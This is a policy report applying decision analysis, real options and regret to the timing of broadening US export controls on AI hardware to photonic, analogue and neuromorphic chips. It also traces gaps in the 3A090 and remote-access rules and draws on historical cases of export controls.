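# When to broaden controls on AI hardware: real options, regret and robust decision making under technological surprise

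## What decision is being timed?

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling, tracking or conditioning access to computing hardware. The best-known example is the set of export controls that the United States placed on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022 and has widened several times since. Those controls mostly cover digital chips, and they work because very few firms can make the best ones. If another kind of hardware became good enough to train or run large AI models, a government that wanted to keep control would have to extend the rules to cover it. Extending them early would burden an industry that may never matter for AI, but if the government waits too long, the hardware may have spread too widely for the rules to accomplish much. Decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers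 several ways to think about when to act.

### Why governments control hardware

Building a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is by far the easiest of the three to govern. Data and algorithms are information, which others can easily copy once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, so a state can deny them to particular buyers, count them and measure their speed. It can also detect them, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing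 unaffected.

Their remaining reason is the supply chain, on which the timing problem depends. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, still made all of these machines in April 2026, according to Asia Times' *ASML as the last polite monopolist* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) counted three companies with factories able to produce a modern graphics processing unit (GPU), the digital chip that does most AI work: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC held nearly 70% of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2025, and Samsung was second with 7.2%, according to New Kerala's *TSMC Captures 70% of Global Chip Market as AI Demand Soars* (2026).

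A government can use that concentration to control even chips made abroad. Rasser and Wolf (2022) explain how the United States did it in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. Firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply 90% of the equipment for making advanced chips, and every chip factory (or "fab") in the world uses at least some American equipment. The United States claims jurisdiction over advanced GPUs made with such equipment, so its licence rules cover chips that a Taiwanese company makes for an Asian customer. These fab-centred controls work because advanced digital chips come from a few fabs using a few suppliers' tools. If production were less concentrated, buyers could avoid the same rules by going elsewhere.

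### Hardware that might escape

In this report, a hardware shift occurs when a kind of computing hardware not covered by current controls becomes competitive for large AI workloads. At least four kinds of hardware could do this.

- Photonic chips compute with light instead of electric current.
- Analogue in-memory chips hold a model's numbers as physical quantities, such as electrical conductance, in a grid of wires, and do the arithmetic inside the grid.
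- Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory and processing together and by working only when a signal, called a spike, arrives.
- Superconducting chips run at temperatures close to absolute zero, where current flows without resistance.

Photonic chips offer the most obvious way around the fabs. *Controlling Light*, an analysis of events in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites Chinese press reports in which the president of Sintone, a Beijing firm, said that China can make the chips at home because their production needs no EUV machines. A prominent Chinese economist described the technology that year as a chance to "change lanes and overtake". Researchers at Tsinghua University also claimed that their prototype photonic chip, ACCEL, ran certain computer-vision tasks 3,000 times faster than a top GPU. The Chinese chipmaker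 SMIC had reportedly made it with a decades-old 180-nanometre process.

The claim is narrower than it sounds because ACCEL performs a fixed set of analogue operations and cannot run arbitrary software, according to TechRadar's *Not exactly a DeepSeek moment for AI accelerators*. Neither ACCEL nor LightGen, a newer Chinese optical chip, can replace GPUs in training large models. CSIS judged that optical computing may be years, if not decades, away. The nearer-term use of photonics is to carry data between ordinary digital chips, which adds to demand for those chips.

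Neuromorphic hardware raises a different problem, which is how to measure it. Many AI rules set their thresholds in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a digital chip. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that such thresholds could overlook powerful neuromorphic systems, because they compute with sparse spikes that this unit does not describe. Its main example is NorthPole, an IBM chip that ran a language model of 3 billion parameters with lower latency and better energy efficiency than GPUs. But that test involved running a small, already trained model, which is very different from training a large one. Sastry and colleagues add that neuromorphic chips probably still need the ordinary silicon supply chain in the short term. If so, a government could keep its control over the fabs and would mainly have to rewrite its thresholds.

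The other two candidates are harder to classify. In-memory grids resemble the wiring of electronic neuromorphic chips, and *Prospects and applications of photonic neural networks* (2021) identifies the density of that wiring as a major limit that holds such chips to megahertz speeds. Governance researchers have mostly studied other hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build controls into chips, does not cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing, and notes that quantum and optical computing remain less explored.

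Sastry and colleagues gave the subject only a footnote in 2024, in which they called optical computing mostly speculative and observed that better hardware would not remove the need for computing power. That seems right. Large AI systems would still need large, visible machines after a shift, but a government could lose the ability to decide who gets them, a concern the footnote does not address.

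### Three plans

Broad control now means extending licence requirements to the new kind of hardware before it is competitive. Waiting means leaving the rules alone until a shift is obvious, without monitoring for one or drafting a rule in the meantime. Preparing means monitoring for a shift and keeping a drafted rule ready, then imposing controls only if a warning comes. Waiting is defined more narrowly here than in everyday speech, so a ministry that holds off on controls but pays two analysts to follow photonics is already preparing. Some controls already exist, since the United States and its allies have long barred exports to China of the technology for producing optical and neural computers, as Rasser and Wolf mention in passing.

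Broadening controls now would mean specifying which technology to control, and nobody knows which one to choose. *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025), an overview of the field, concludes that no single system is certain to become the platform of the future. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for preparing, though they discuss AI regulation in general rather than hardware. They argue that governments predict technology badly, citing a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also argue that recruiting experts and designing legal powers takes years, which is a reason not to wait. One of their proposals is the if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs. A hardware rule drafted in advance and tied to a warning would be an example.

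A government that declines to broaden controls this year can still do so later. Lists of controlled technology become too loose when something new appears and too strict when a controlled item is freely on sale, so Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing them at least once a year. The United States has also revisited its controls, though less regularly. In 2023 it tightened its 2022 rules to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates. Many then rented computing power from data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against that too, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Each extension followed an existing workaround. A hardware shift could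 be the next workaround, and a harder one to close, because all the earlier ones still relied on American-designed chips.

Controls can also be withdrawn. The November rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration that the bureau had already said it would not enforce, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But repealing a rule does not undo all its effects. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the chip controls created path dependency in American policy, and that more hardware controls would add to adversaries' incentive to build a separate computing ecosystem. A country that has begun to build one has little reason to stop when the controls are repealed.

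The late error is only partly reversible because buyers keep the chips they have already bought, and engineers keep the knowledge of how to make them. A late rule may still recover some control. The November 2026 rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the operator starts selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It can do so because the chips fall under American jurisdiction, which might not cover hardware built without American tools or technology.

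Meanwhile, new information becomes available. In 2023 CSIS could not find out what had happened to a photonic production line that Sintone was reportedly building. By 2025 a pilot line in Wuxi was mass-producing six-inch photonic wafers, and in June 2026 Shanghai opened a state laboratory for photonic computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. A government watching these events would have learned that China can make photonic parts in volume, but not yet whether those parts can handle large AI workloads.

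Uncertainty can also be a reason to act early. In 2022 some critics of the chip controls thought Washington would have more leverage later, as AI came to need ever more computing power. Rasser and Wolf supported acting at once, replying that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend, especially when they concern a rival that hides its progress. Their argument fits GPUs well, because those chips already mattered and American firms already led in them, but it fits photonics less well. The United States is the biggest customer for China's photonics hardware, Tom's Hardware notes, so it has less leverage to lose by waiting.

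### A first comparison

A small example makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose that the chance of a hardware shift in the next ten years is 5%, and that the possible outcomes carry these costs, in arbitrary units:

| Outcome | Cost | What the cost consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Broad control now, no shift | 10 | The burden of a control that proved unnecessary |
| Broad control now, then a shift | 30 | The same burden of 10, plus 20 of harm that the control fails to prevent |
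| Waiting, then a shift | 100 | The harm from a shift that spreads before anyone acts |

Waiting costs 0 if no shift occurs. All the numbers, including the 5%, are invented for illustration. There is some evidence for the pattern behind them: controls carry costs, some hardware gets past them, and hardware is hard to recall once it has spread. There is no evidence here for the sizes of the numbers, including the assumption that acting late costs ten times as much as acting needlessly.

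Broad control now costs 10 whatever happens and another 20 if a shift comes, so at a 5% probability of a shift its expected cost is 10 + 20 × 0.05 = 11. Waiting costs 100 if a shift comes and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 100 × 0.05 = 5, less than half as much. The expected cost of waiting rises faster with the probability *p* of a shift, and the two plans are equal when 10 + 20*p* = 100*p*, or *p* = 12.5%. Above that, broad control now has the lower expected cost.

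The break-even probability is the burden of the control divided by the harm it prevents, here 10 / (100 − 20), or 12.5%. So the result depends on three guesses besides the 5%. If a late response led to 220 units of harm instead of 100, the break-even would fall to 5% and the plans would tie. A lighter rule with a burden of 4 would also produce a tie. If the control left 80 units of harm instead of 20, the break-even would rise to 50%. The last case matters because an American licence rule might do little about photonic chips that Chinese factories make on their own old equipment.

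The calculation also assumes that the control does not change the odds of a shift, but CSIS warns that export controls could push China to put more resources into technologies such as photonics. If broad control now doubled the chance of a shift to 10%, its expected cost would rise only from 11 to 12. The larger danger is that hardware developed in response to a control would be the least subject to it, which would also increase the 20 units of remaining harm.

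The comparison so far treats the choice as a single bet, made today on an agreed probability. It also leaves out preparing, whose cost depends on how good the warning is. Real options analysis includes the value of being able, but not obliged, to take a costly and hard-to-reverse step later, when more is known. The value of information is how much the government lowers the expected cost of a decision by learning something before making it, so it limits what monitoring is worth. Regret is the gap between the cost of the chosen action and the cost of the best action for the state that occurred. Waiting through a shift has a regret of 70, because it costs 100 and timely control would have cost 30. A government can compare plans by regret without putting a probability on the shift. Robust decision making (RDM) tests plans across many possible futures to find where each one fails, then chooses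 or repairs a plan that does acceptably in most of them. This helps when one adviser puts the chance of a shift at 2% and another at 20%.

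## Which chips do today's rules reach, and which do they miss?

American export controls rely on the Commerce Control List, which gives each item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a technical description. A product that fits none of the more restrictive entries can usually be exported without a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the list, created both entries in October 2022. 3A090 originally covered powerful optical and other analogue chips as well as digital ones. BIS dropped the analogue chips a year later, so broadening the controls to prepare for a hardware shift would partly restore an earlier rule.

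### The 2022 text

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting working memory, and that scored at least 4,800 for computing performance. A digital chip's score was its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For example, a chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers would score 4,800.

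Analogue chips need a different method, because a light level or an electrical conductance has no length in bits. Paragraph a.3 of the entry multiplied their speed by a fixed 8, so they reached the limit of 4,800 at 600 trillion operations a second. The paragraph applied to "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units, which can distinguish more than the two states of a digital bit. For hybrid chips, paragraph a.4 added the scores of the different parts. A chip with a digital score of 2,000 and an optical score of 3,000 would have exceeded the limit, though neither part would have done so alone.

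A technical note defined the computing units very broadly, as anything that produces one or more outputs from one or more inputs, with or without adjustable weights. Its examples included units based on photonics, memristors (components whose resistance records a value), spintronics (which uses the spin of electrons) and spikes, so the definition covered photonic, analogue in-memory and neuromorphic chips. The note did not name superconducting chips, but one that computed with ordinary digital logic would have come under the digital paragraphs.

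In October 2022, the United States adopted broad control over several kinds of hardware that were far from competitive for large AI workloads. The entry took effect on 21 October, and its replacement took effect just under 13 months later, on 17 November 2023.

### The 2023 rewrite

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed paragraphs a.1 to a.4 and redefined the item as a chip with one or more "digital processing units". It also introduced a new score, total processing performance (TPP):

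TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The factor of 2 appears because the industry counts each step as two operations. A chip falls into the stricter tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips.

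One of BIS's two reasons for the change was that companies could not work out the old score. Commenters pointed out that the rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. For example, if a unit multiplies 100 signals by 100 stored weights and adds up the results, the usual count is 100 multiplications and 99 additions, or 199 operations. The 2022 note treated each weight as a further input and assigned 2*N* − 1 operations to *N* inputs, which gives 2 × 200 − 1 = 399. BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation, then decided with its technical advisory committee that simpler text would be better.

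The other reason was that buyers could get around the rule. BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The density test stops a buyer from replacing a few large chips with many small ones. The new paragraphs also leave out the data-transfer test, although BIS states in one of its replies to commenters that the test remains.

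Neither reason explains why analogue chips dropped out of the control. A fixed multiplier of 8 is simple to apply, and BIS could have kept it alongside the new formula. BIS did not mention analogue chips in its replies to comments on 3A090 or in its explanation of the new wording. It described the new paragraphs as an expansion of the control, which is correct for digital chips but wrong for purely analogue ones. The omission may have been a side effect of the simplification, or BIS may have decided that these chips did not yet warrant a control. The published explanation doesn't settle which it was, and only a deliberate decision would be evidence about the merits of controlling early.

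BIS has since amended the entry. By April 2026 it contained a presumption that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless the designer or the packaging company meets set conditions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) revised a deadline in that presumption. BIS tightened the entry again in November 2026. The National Law Review's account of the November changes does not report a return of the analogue paragraph. The evidence suggests that the digital definition is still in force, but an exporter would have to check the consolidated regulations for the authoritative wording.

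Two of the 2023 notes mention hardware that can be analogue, but neither extends the controls to analogue chips. One lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the chips that 3A090 includes. The list only gives examples of chips that meet the entry's tests, and both kinds can be built digitally. BIS had used the same list in 2022, when a separate paragraph covered analogue units. The other note says that "computers" in 4A090 include analogue computers. A computer falls under 4A090 only if it contains a chip that meets the limit in 3A090.a, so this note adds nothing for a machine whose chips are all analogue.

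### An optical accelerator under both texts

Suppose a company sells a hypothetical optical accelerator for data centres, advertised at 1,000 trillion operations a second. Under the 2022 text the chip scores 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800, and it needs a licence for China if it can also exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. If it can exchange only 500 gigabytes a second, even the broader rule does not cover it.

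Under the 2023 text, whether 3A090 covers an optical chip depends on how the company builds it. A purely optical chip has no digital processing unit, so it falls outside the entry at any speed. Hybrid chips, which use light for multiplication and digital circuits for the rest, are harder to classify. The TPP formula adds up performance over "all processing units" on the chip, without the word "digital", so BIS could argue that one digital unit brings the whole chip into the entry, including the optical part. The company could reply that only the digital unit's performance should count. The entry's notes do not define a digital processing unit, so both readings are possible.

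Even on BIS's reading, the score depends on precision. The chip performs 500 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000 if the optical part accepts 8-bit inputs and 4,000 if it accepts 4-bit inputs. The lower figure is below the main limit, so whether the chip is controlled would then depend on the density test. That test counts only chip area made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced fabs. Chips made with old processes, such as ACCEL, use flat transistors, so the relevant area is zero and the density is undefined.

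A company could also put the digital processor on a separate chip elsewhere on the circuit board. The entry would then not cover the optical chip, and the digital chip would need a licence only if it was powerful enough by itself.

| Kind of chip | October 2022 text | October 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Digital GPU | Covered above the limits for computing and data transfer | Covered above the computing limits |
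| Photonic or in-memory, purely analogue | Covered above the same limits | Not covered |
| Photonic or in-memory, with digital units on the chip | Covered; scores added together | Unclear |
| Neuromorphic, analogue | Covered above the same limits | Not covered |
| Neuromorphic, digital | Covered above the same limits | Covered, but may score low |
| Superconducting, with digital logic | Covered above the same limits | Covered above the computing limits |

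Digital neuromorphic chips score low because of the measurement problem that Kashif and colleagues described. TPP counts multiply-accumulate steps, and a chip that only adds up arriving spikes performs few of them. The rule also measures performance on dense data, where every value enters the calculation, so skipping inactive values does not raise a spiking chip's score.

A chip outside 3A090 is still listed under ECCN 3A991.p if it reaches 8 trillion operations a second, whether or not it is digital. But this entry exists for anti-terrorism reasons, and in 2022 BIS named Iran, Syria and North Korea as the destinations affected. A seller could therefore ship the optical accelerator to an ordinary commercial buyer in China without a licence, unless another rule applied to the buyer or the intended use.

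Restoring paragraph a.3 would fix only part of this, because other rules were also written for digital chips. BIS tells fabs to be suspicious of an order if the product has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a photonic chip could easily fall outside those criteria. The presumption about advanced logic chips would not cover a chip from an old production line either. A separate control on items for Chinese supercomputers defines a supercomputer by its speed on 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so a low-precision analogue machine might never qualify.

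### A much older entry for optical computers

Another entry on the list names this hardware directly. ECCN 4A004 covers "neural computers", "optical computers" and systolic array computers, which are an unusual digital design. It sets no minimum speed. All three items already appear in an archived copy of the list's computer chapter, *Category 4*, in a folder labelled 2001. If the label is right, the entry is at least 25 years old, and it may be much older. CSIS still considered optical computing a distant prospect in 2023, so governments can control a computing technology long before it has a market.

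The entry may not cover newer hybrid accelerators, which combine optics and electronics. Its 2023 text defines an optical computer as one that represents data with light and "whose computational logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices". In a typical hybrid accelerator, light carries out a multiplication, a detector turns the result into an electrical signal, and digital circuits process that signal before the next optical step. Because the optical devices are coupled through electronics, the seller has a good argument that the definition does not apply. BIS could answer that the devices within each optical step are directly coupled. The entry also covers components specially designed for optical computers, but a hybrid accelerator's components can qualify only if the accelerator itself counts as an optical computer.

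The same text defines a neural computer as a device that imitates neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of its connections based on earlier data. That definition describes a chip that learns, so it poorly fits a chip that runs a model trained elsewhere with fixed weights. In-memory chips are harder to place because their stored weights are adjustable, but the wiring usually sets the number of connections. A company can ask BIS for a formal classification, though no public ruling on a modern hybrid accelerator seems to exist.

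The old chapter also covered hybrid computers, which combine analogue and digital parts. *Category 4* put them in ECCN 4A002, under national security controls, if they had at least 32 channels for converting analogue signals into digital ones at a set precision and speed. By 2023 the same thresholds had moved to 4A994, which carries only the anti-terrorism control. So the controls on this family of machines have weakened at least twice, once for hybrid computers and once for analogue chips.

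The 4A004 entry is therefore an unreliable backstop. A fully optical computer would need a licence for export to China today on national security grounds, regardless of any change to 3A090. But the definition works least well for hybrids, which are the machines most likely to reach the market first.

### How the remote-access rule inherits the gap

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 restricts the renting of computing power as well as shipments of hardware. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that covered items are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of TPP, equivalent to 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each, to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The National Law Review explains that linked data centres count together and that access through an intermediary also counts. If a data centre refuses to identify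 its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule excludes computing used only to recommend products or content, and BIS reviews other applications case by case.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the parties file monthly reports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

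According to Holland & Knight, these rules apply only to items in 3A090 and 4A090, items in the matching ".z" paragraphs elsewhere on the list, and related software and technology. BIS created the ".z" paragraphs in 2023 for products that belong to another entry but also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. So the data-centre rule doesn't cover a chip that falls outside 3A090.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 3,000 of the purely optical accelerators from the example and rents them all to a Chinese AI company. Under the 2022 formula they would score 24 million, twice the new threshold. But they contain no digital processing unit, so the 2023 definition doesn't cover them. Neither the data-centre rule nor the new rule on shipments to Malaysia requires a licence for them, and the customer checks don't apply. The ordinary processors that run the accelerators would trigger these rules only if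 they were themselves powerful enough to fall under 3A090.

The 4A004 entry does not close this gap. Its ".z" paragraph covers an optical computer only if the machine also meets the limits in 4A090, so it must contain a chip that qualifies under 3A090.a. An all-optical computer may therefore need an export licence but still fall outside the data-centre rule, so later selling its computing time would need no licence under that rule.

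This dependence also makes the gap easier to close. If BIS added analogue chips to 3A090, the newer rule would cover them without any change to its list of entries. But the rule would need a way to convert analogue performance into TPP, the unit used for its data-centre threshold. The fixed multiplier of 8 from 2022 would be an obvious starting point. Chinese chips made without American technology would still not be covered.

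### How long the remote-access gap stayed open

Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres gives a rough measure of how quickly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closes a gap it knows about. The earliest official notice appears to be the October 2023 rule, in which BIS cited public reports of Chinese companies using controlled chips in data centres outside China. BIS also asked cloud providers whether further regulation was needed and whether they could comply with it. The rule that closed the gap took effect about 37 months later, on 19 November 2026. Data centres already serving Chinese companies had another 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

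BIS had taken smaller steps in between. Licence conditions for exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Those conditions applied only to chips sold under such licences, so they placed no new limits on data centres in third countries.

BIS does not accept that there was a gap. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them or used most of their computing power remotely. Few companies seem to have understood it that way. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced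 AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. Companies built and rented data centres based on what they believed was allowed, so for a decision about timing, that belief matters more than BIS's later interpretation, and 37 months is the better figure.

That delay is probably longer than BIS would need to cover a new kind of chip. Much of it came from doubt about whether BIS could regulate a service, and the agency had supported a bill in Congress to give it clearer authority. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, since BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. BIS plainly has the power to list chips, because they are goods. Its 2023 changes to the chip entry, including the density test, took effect about 13 months after it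 announced the original controls. Adding a missing kind of chip may take closer to that long, provided that BIS already knows how to describe and measure it.

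## What does acting too early cost, and what does acting too late cost?

If BIS needs about a year to add a missing kind of chip to its control list, the harm from the delay depends on what buyers can obtain during that year. Writing the rule sooner also does harm. Past export controls show what each kind of harm consists of and how much of it a later government can undo, but they can't provide real figures to replace the invented 100 and 10 in the running example.

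### What an unnecessary control costs

Most of the cost of acting too early falls on the country that imposes the control and on its allies. Repealing the control would end some of that cost quickly and the rest slowly or never.

| Part of the cost | How it arises | Can repeal undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Exporters classify products, check customers and apply for licences | Mostly: the work stops, though the money is gone |
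| Lost sales and research income | Sellers lose customers, and with them money for the next product | Partly: some customers will have changed supplier |
| Slower research at home | Firms avoid projects that might come under the control | Partly: firms can restart projects, but they have lost the years |
| Allied friction | Allies lose sales to a rule they did not choose | Partly, and slowly |
| Faster foreign substitution | Buyers develop or find a replacement | Hardly at all |

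Ezell and Foote (2019), in *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy*, tried to estimate the lost sales. They wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that has a stake in the answer because it receives funding from technology companies. A 2018 law had required BIS to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and BIS was considering 14 broad categories. One was advanced computing, for which BIS gave the example "memory-centric logic", so hardware of roughly the in-memory kind was a candidate for control four years before the 2022 chip rule.

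They forecast that American firms would lose between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years. The range comes from assuming that controls would stop 5, 10 or 20% of exports from 12 high-technology sectors to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Those exports came to about $49 billion a year, and 5% of that gives their lowest first-year loss of $2.4 billion. The forecast therefore multiplies exports by an assumed percentage, with no evidence for choosing 5% over, say, 1%. Aerospace accounts for 38% of the loss. Semiconductors and computers account for about a fifth, or between $0.5 billion and $2.1 billion in the first year.

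A control on hardware that isn't yet competitive should cost far less in sales, because Chinese AI companies have little reason to buy it. Its cost would come mainly from discouraged research and substitution abroad. Ezell and Foote explain that controls can discourage research by, for example, requiring a firm to get a licence before a foreign employee or partner can work with controlled technology, which delays products and makes hiring harder. Their forecast doesn't estimate the cost of this lost research.

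### What Chinese firms did after the 2007 rule

The best evidence on substitution comes from an older control. In July 2006 BIS disclosed a draft rule restricting exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses, covering 77 customs categories. After public comments, BIS dropped 18 categories, and in June 2007 it imposed the control on the other 59.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products BIS considered restricting but dropped. It follows both groups from 2000 to 2013. Both had been buying technology that BIS had considered restricting, so a gap that opened between them after 2007 is likely to be an effect of the control.

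| Outcome for importers of controlled products | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Controlled products imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled products imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
| Patent applications in the controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
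| Sales | −3.4% |

The control clearly reduced access, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. But the firms that lost access also did more research of their own, and their patenting stayed higher for at least six years. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products also increased their patent applications in the controlled technologies by 361%, though from a very low base, from roughly 0.02 applications per firm a year to about 0.09. Liu and colleagues had to reconstruct the supplier links from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so some of these firms may have become suppliers because of the control.

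The rest of the evidence is fairly strong but has some weak points. When the researchers matched each affected firm to a very similar unaffected one, the increases in patents and inventors held up, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which required complete data for every firm, gave weaker results, probably because the sample was much smaller. BIS considered products' military use, how much of them the United States exported and whether other countries sold them when it chose which to drop, so the two groups of firms may have differed in ways that the data don't capture. A patent application also doesn't show that a firm has a working product, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity.

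For the running example, the study supports the worry that a control could make a hardware shift more likely, but it doesn't show by how much. If the chance of a shift rose from 5% to 8.25%, the same 65% increase as in the related patents, the expected cost of broad control now would rise from 11 to 11.65. Even that estimate may be too high for new hardware, because the Chinese firms in the study had lost something they were already using, while a company that has never bought an American photonic accelerator loses nothing it depends on. A control might still encourage Chinese investors by showing that the United States takes the technology seriously, though the 2007 study could not test for that.

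### The satellite controls of 1999

In 1998 Congress found that two American firms had illegally passed sensitive satellite data to China. In response, it required export licences for all commercial satellites and related technology, starting in 1999. Ezell and Foote use the case to warn about broad controls, and it has become the standard example of a premature or excessive control.

How much market share American satellite makers lost because of export controls is disputed, and the figures that Ezell and Foote cite show why it is hard to settle. According to a 2007 Defense Department study, the American share of the communications satellite market fell by 19%, and export controls cost firms $2.4 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006. Ezell and Foote separately put the American share at 41% in the early 2000s. Assuming that was the share after the fall, the earlier share was 60% if "19%"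 means percentage points, or about 51% if it means a proportion of the original share. Either way, the decline does not measure the effect of the controls, because European manufacturers were improving and the telecommunications slump after 2000 reduced orders in the same years. The industry also sells so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can move the shares by several points.

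The evidence on research is more useful for timing. When BIS surveyed the industry in 2014, while preparing to loosen the controls, nearly a third of the affected American firms reported that they had changed their research spending to avoid developing controlled technology. The European Space Agency and others had also tried to avoid American partners and parts. By 2016 the American share had recovered only to 44%. A single order in this industry takes years to complete, so a partial recovery after two years is weak evidence of permanent damage. Still, foreign buyers had 15 years under the controls to design out American parts, and they had little reason to reintroduce them after repeal.

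China went on to build its own satellite industry. The US satellite controls are a better guide to some kinds of new computing hardware than most chip controls are, because they restricted a whole class of products that other countries could also make.

### Lithography machines that China got, and one that it didn't

The harm from acting late is clearest in lithography. ASML sells both the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that China never received and the older immersion machines that China bought in large numbers. EUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, with purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A fab can make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines, but it needs more steps and makes more errors than with EUV.

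SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, and the Dutch government at first granted an export licence, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then lobbied the Dutch government to block the sale, and White House officials showed the prime minister a classified intelligence report, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The licence expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch did not renew it. Silicon UK gives the year as 2018, but the other accounts point to 2019. Van Gerven's *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* points out that the United States had no formal power to stop the sale, so it had to rely on persuasion.

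This control came after the technology was working and a Chinese customer had ordered a machine, so it wasn't early in the usual sense. It was still in time because it preceded the first delivery, and it has lasted because only one company makes the machine.

Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 immersion machines by early 2026, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian news report on a count by an American think tank. About 270 were of one model, the NXT:1980i, 28 were newer and about 45 were older. Chinese firms imported about 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, and spent more than $13 billion over the two years. The think tank estimates that one NXT:1980i, with the right supporting equipment, could print more than 100,000 chips a year in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip. At that rate, ten machines could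 print a million a year. If the estimate is even roughly right, immersion machines no longer limit Chinese production of these chips.

Not all these purchases were a rush to beat a deadline. Dutch controls on some chipmaking tools took effect in January 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and about two-thirds of the NXT:1980i machines arrived after that. Either the rules did not cover those sales or the authorities allowed them. Sales may continue. *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the committee's chairman warned that ASML planned to start shipping some deep ultraviolet machines to China in the autumn. Some of the harm that seems to come from acting late is therefore due to the controls' narrow scope.

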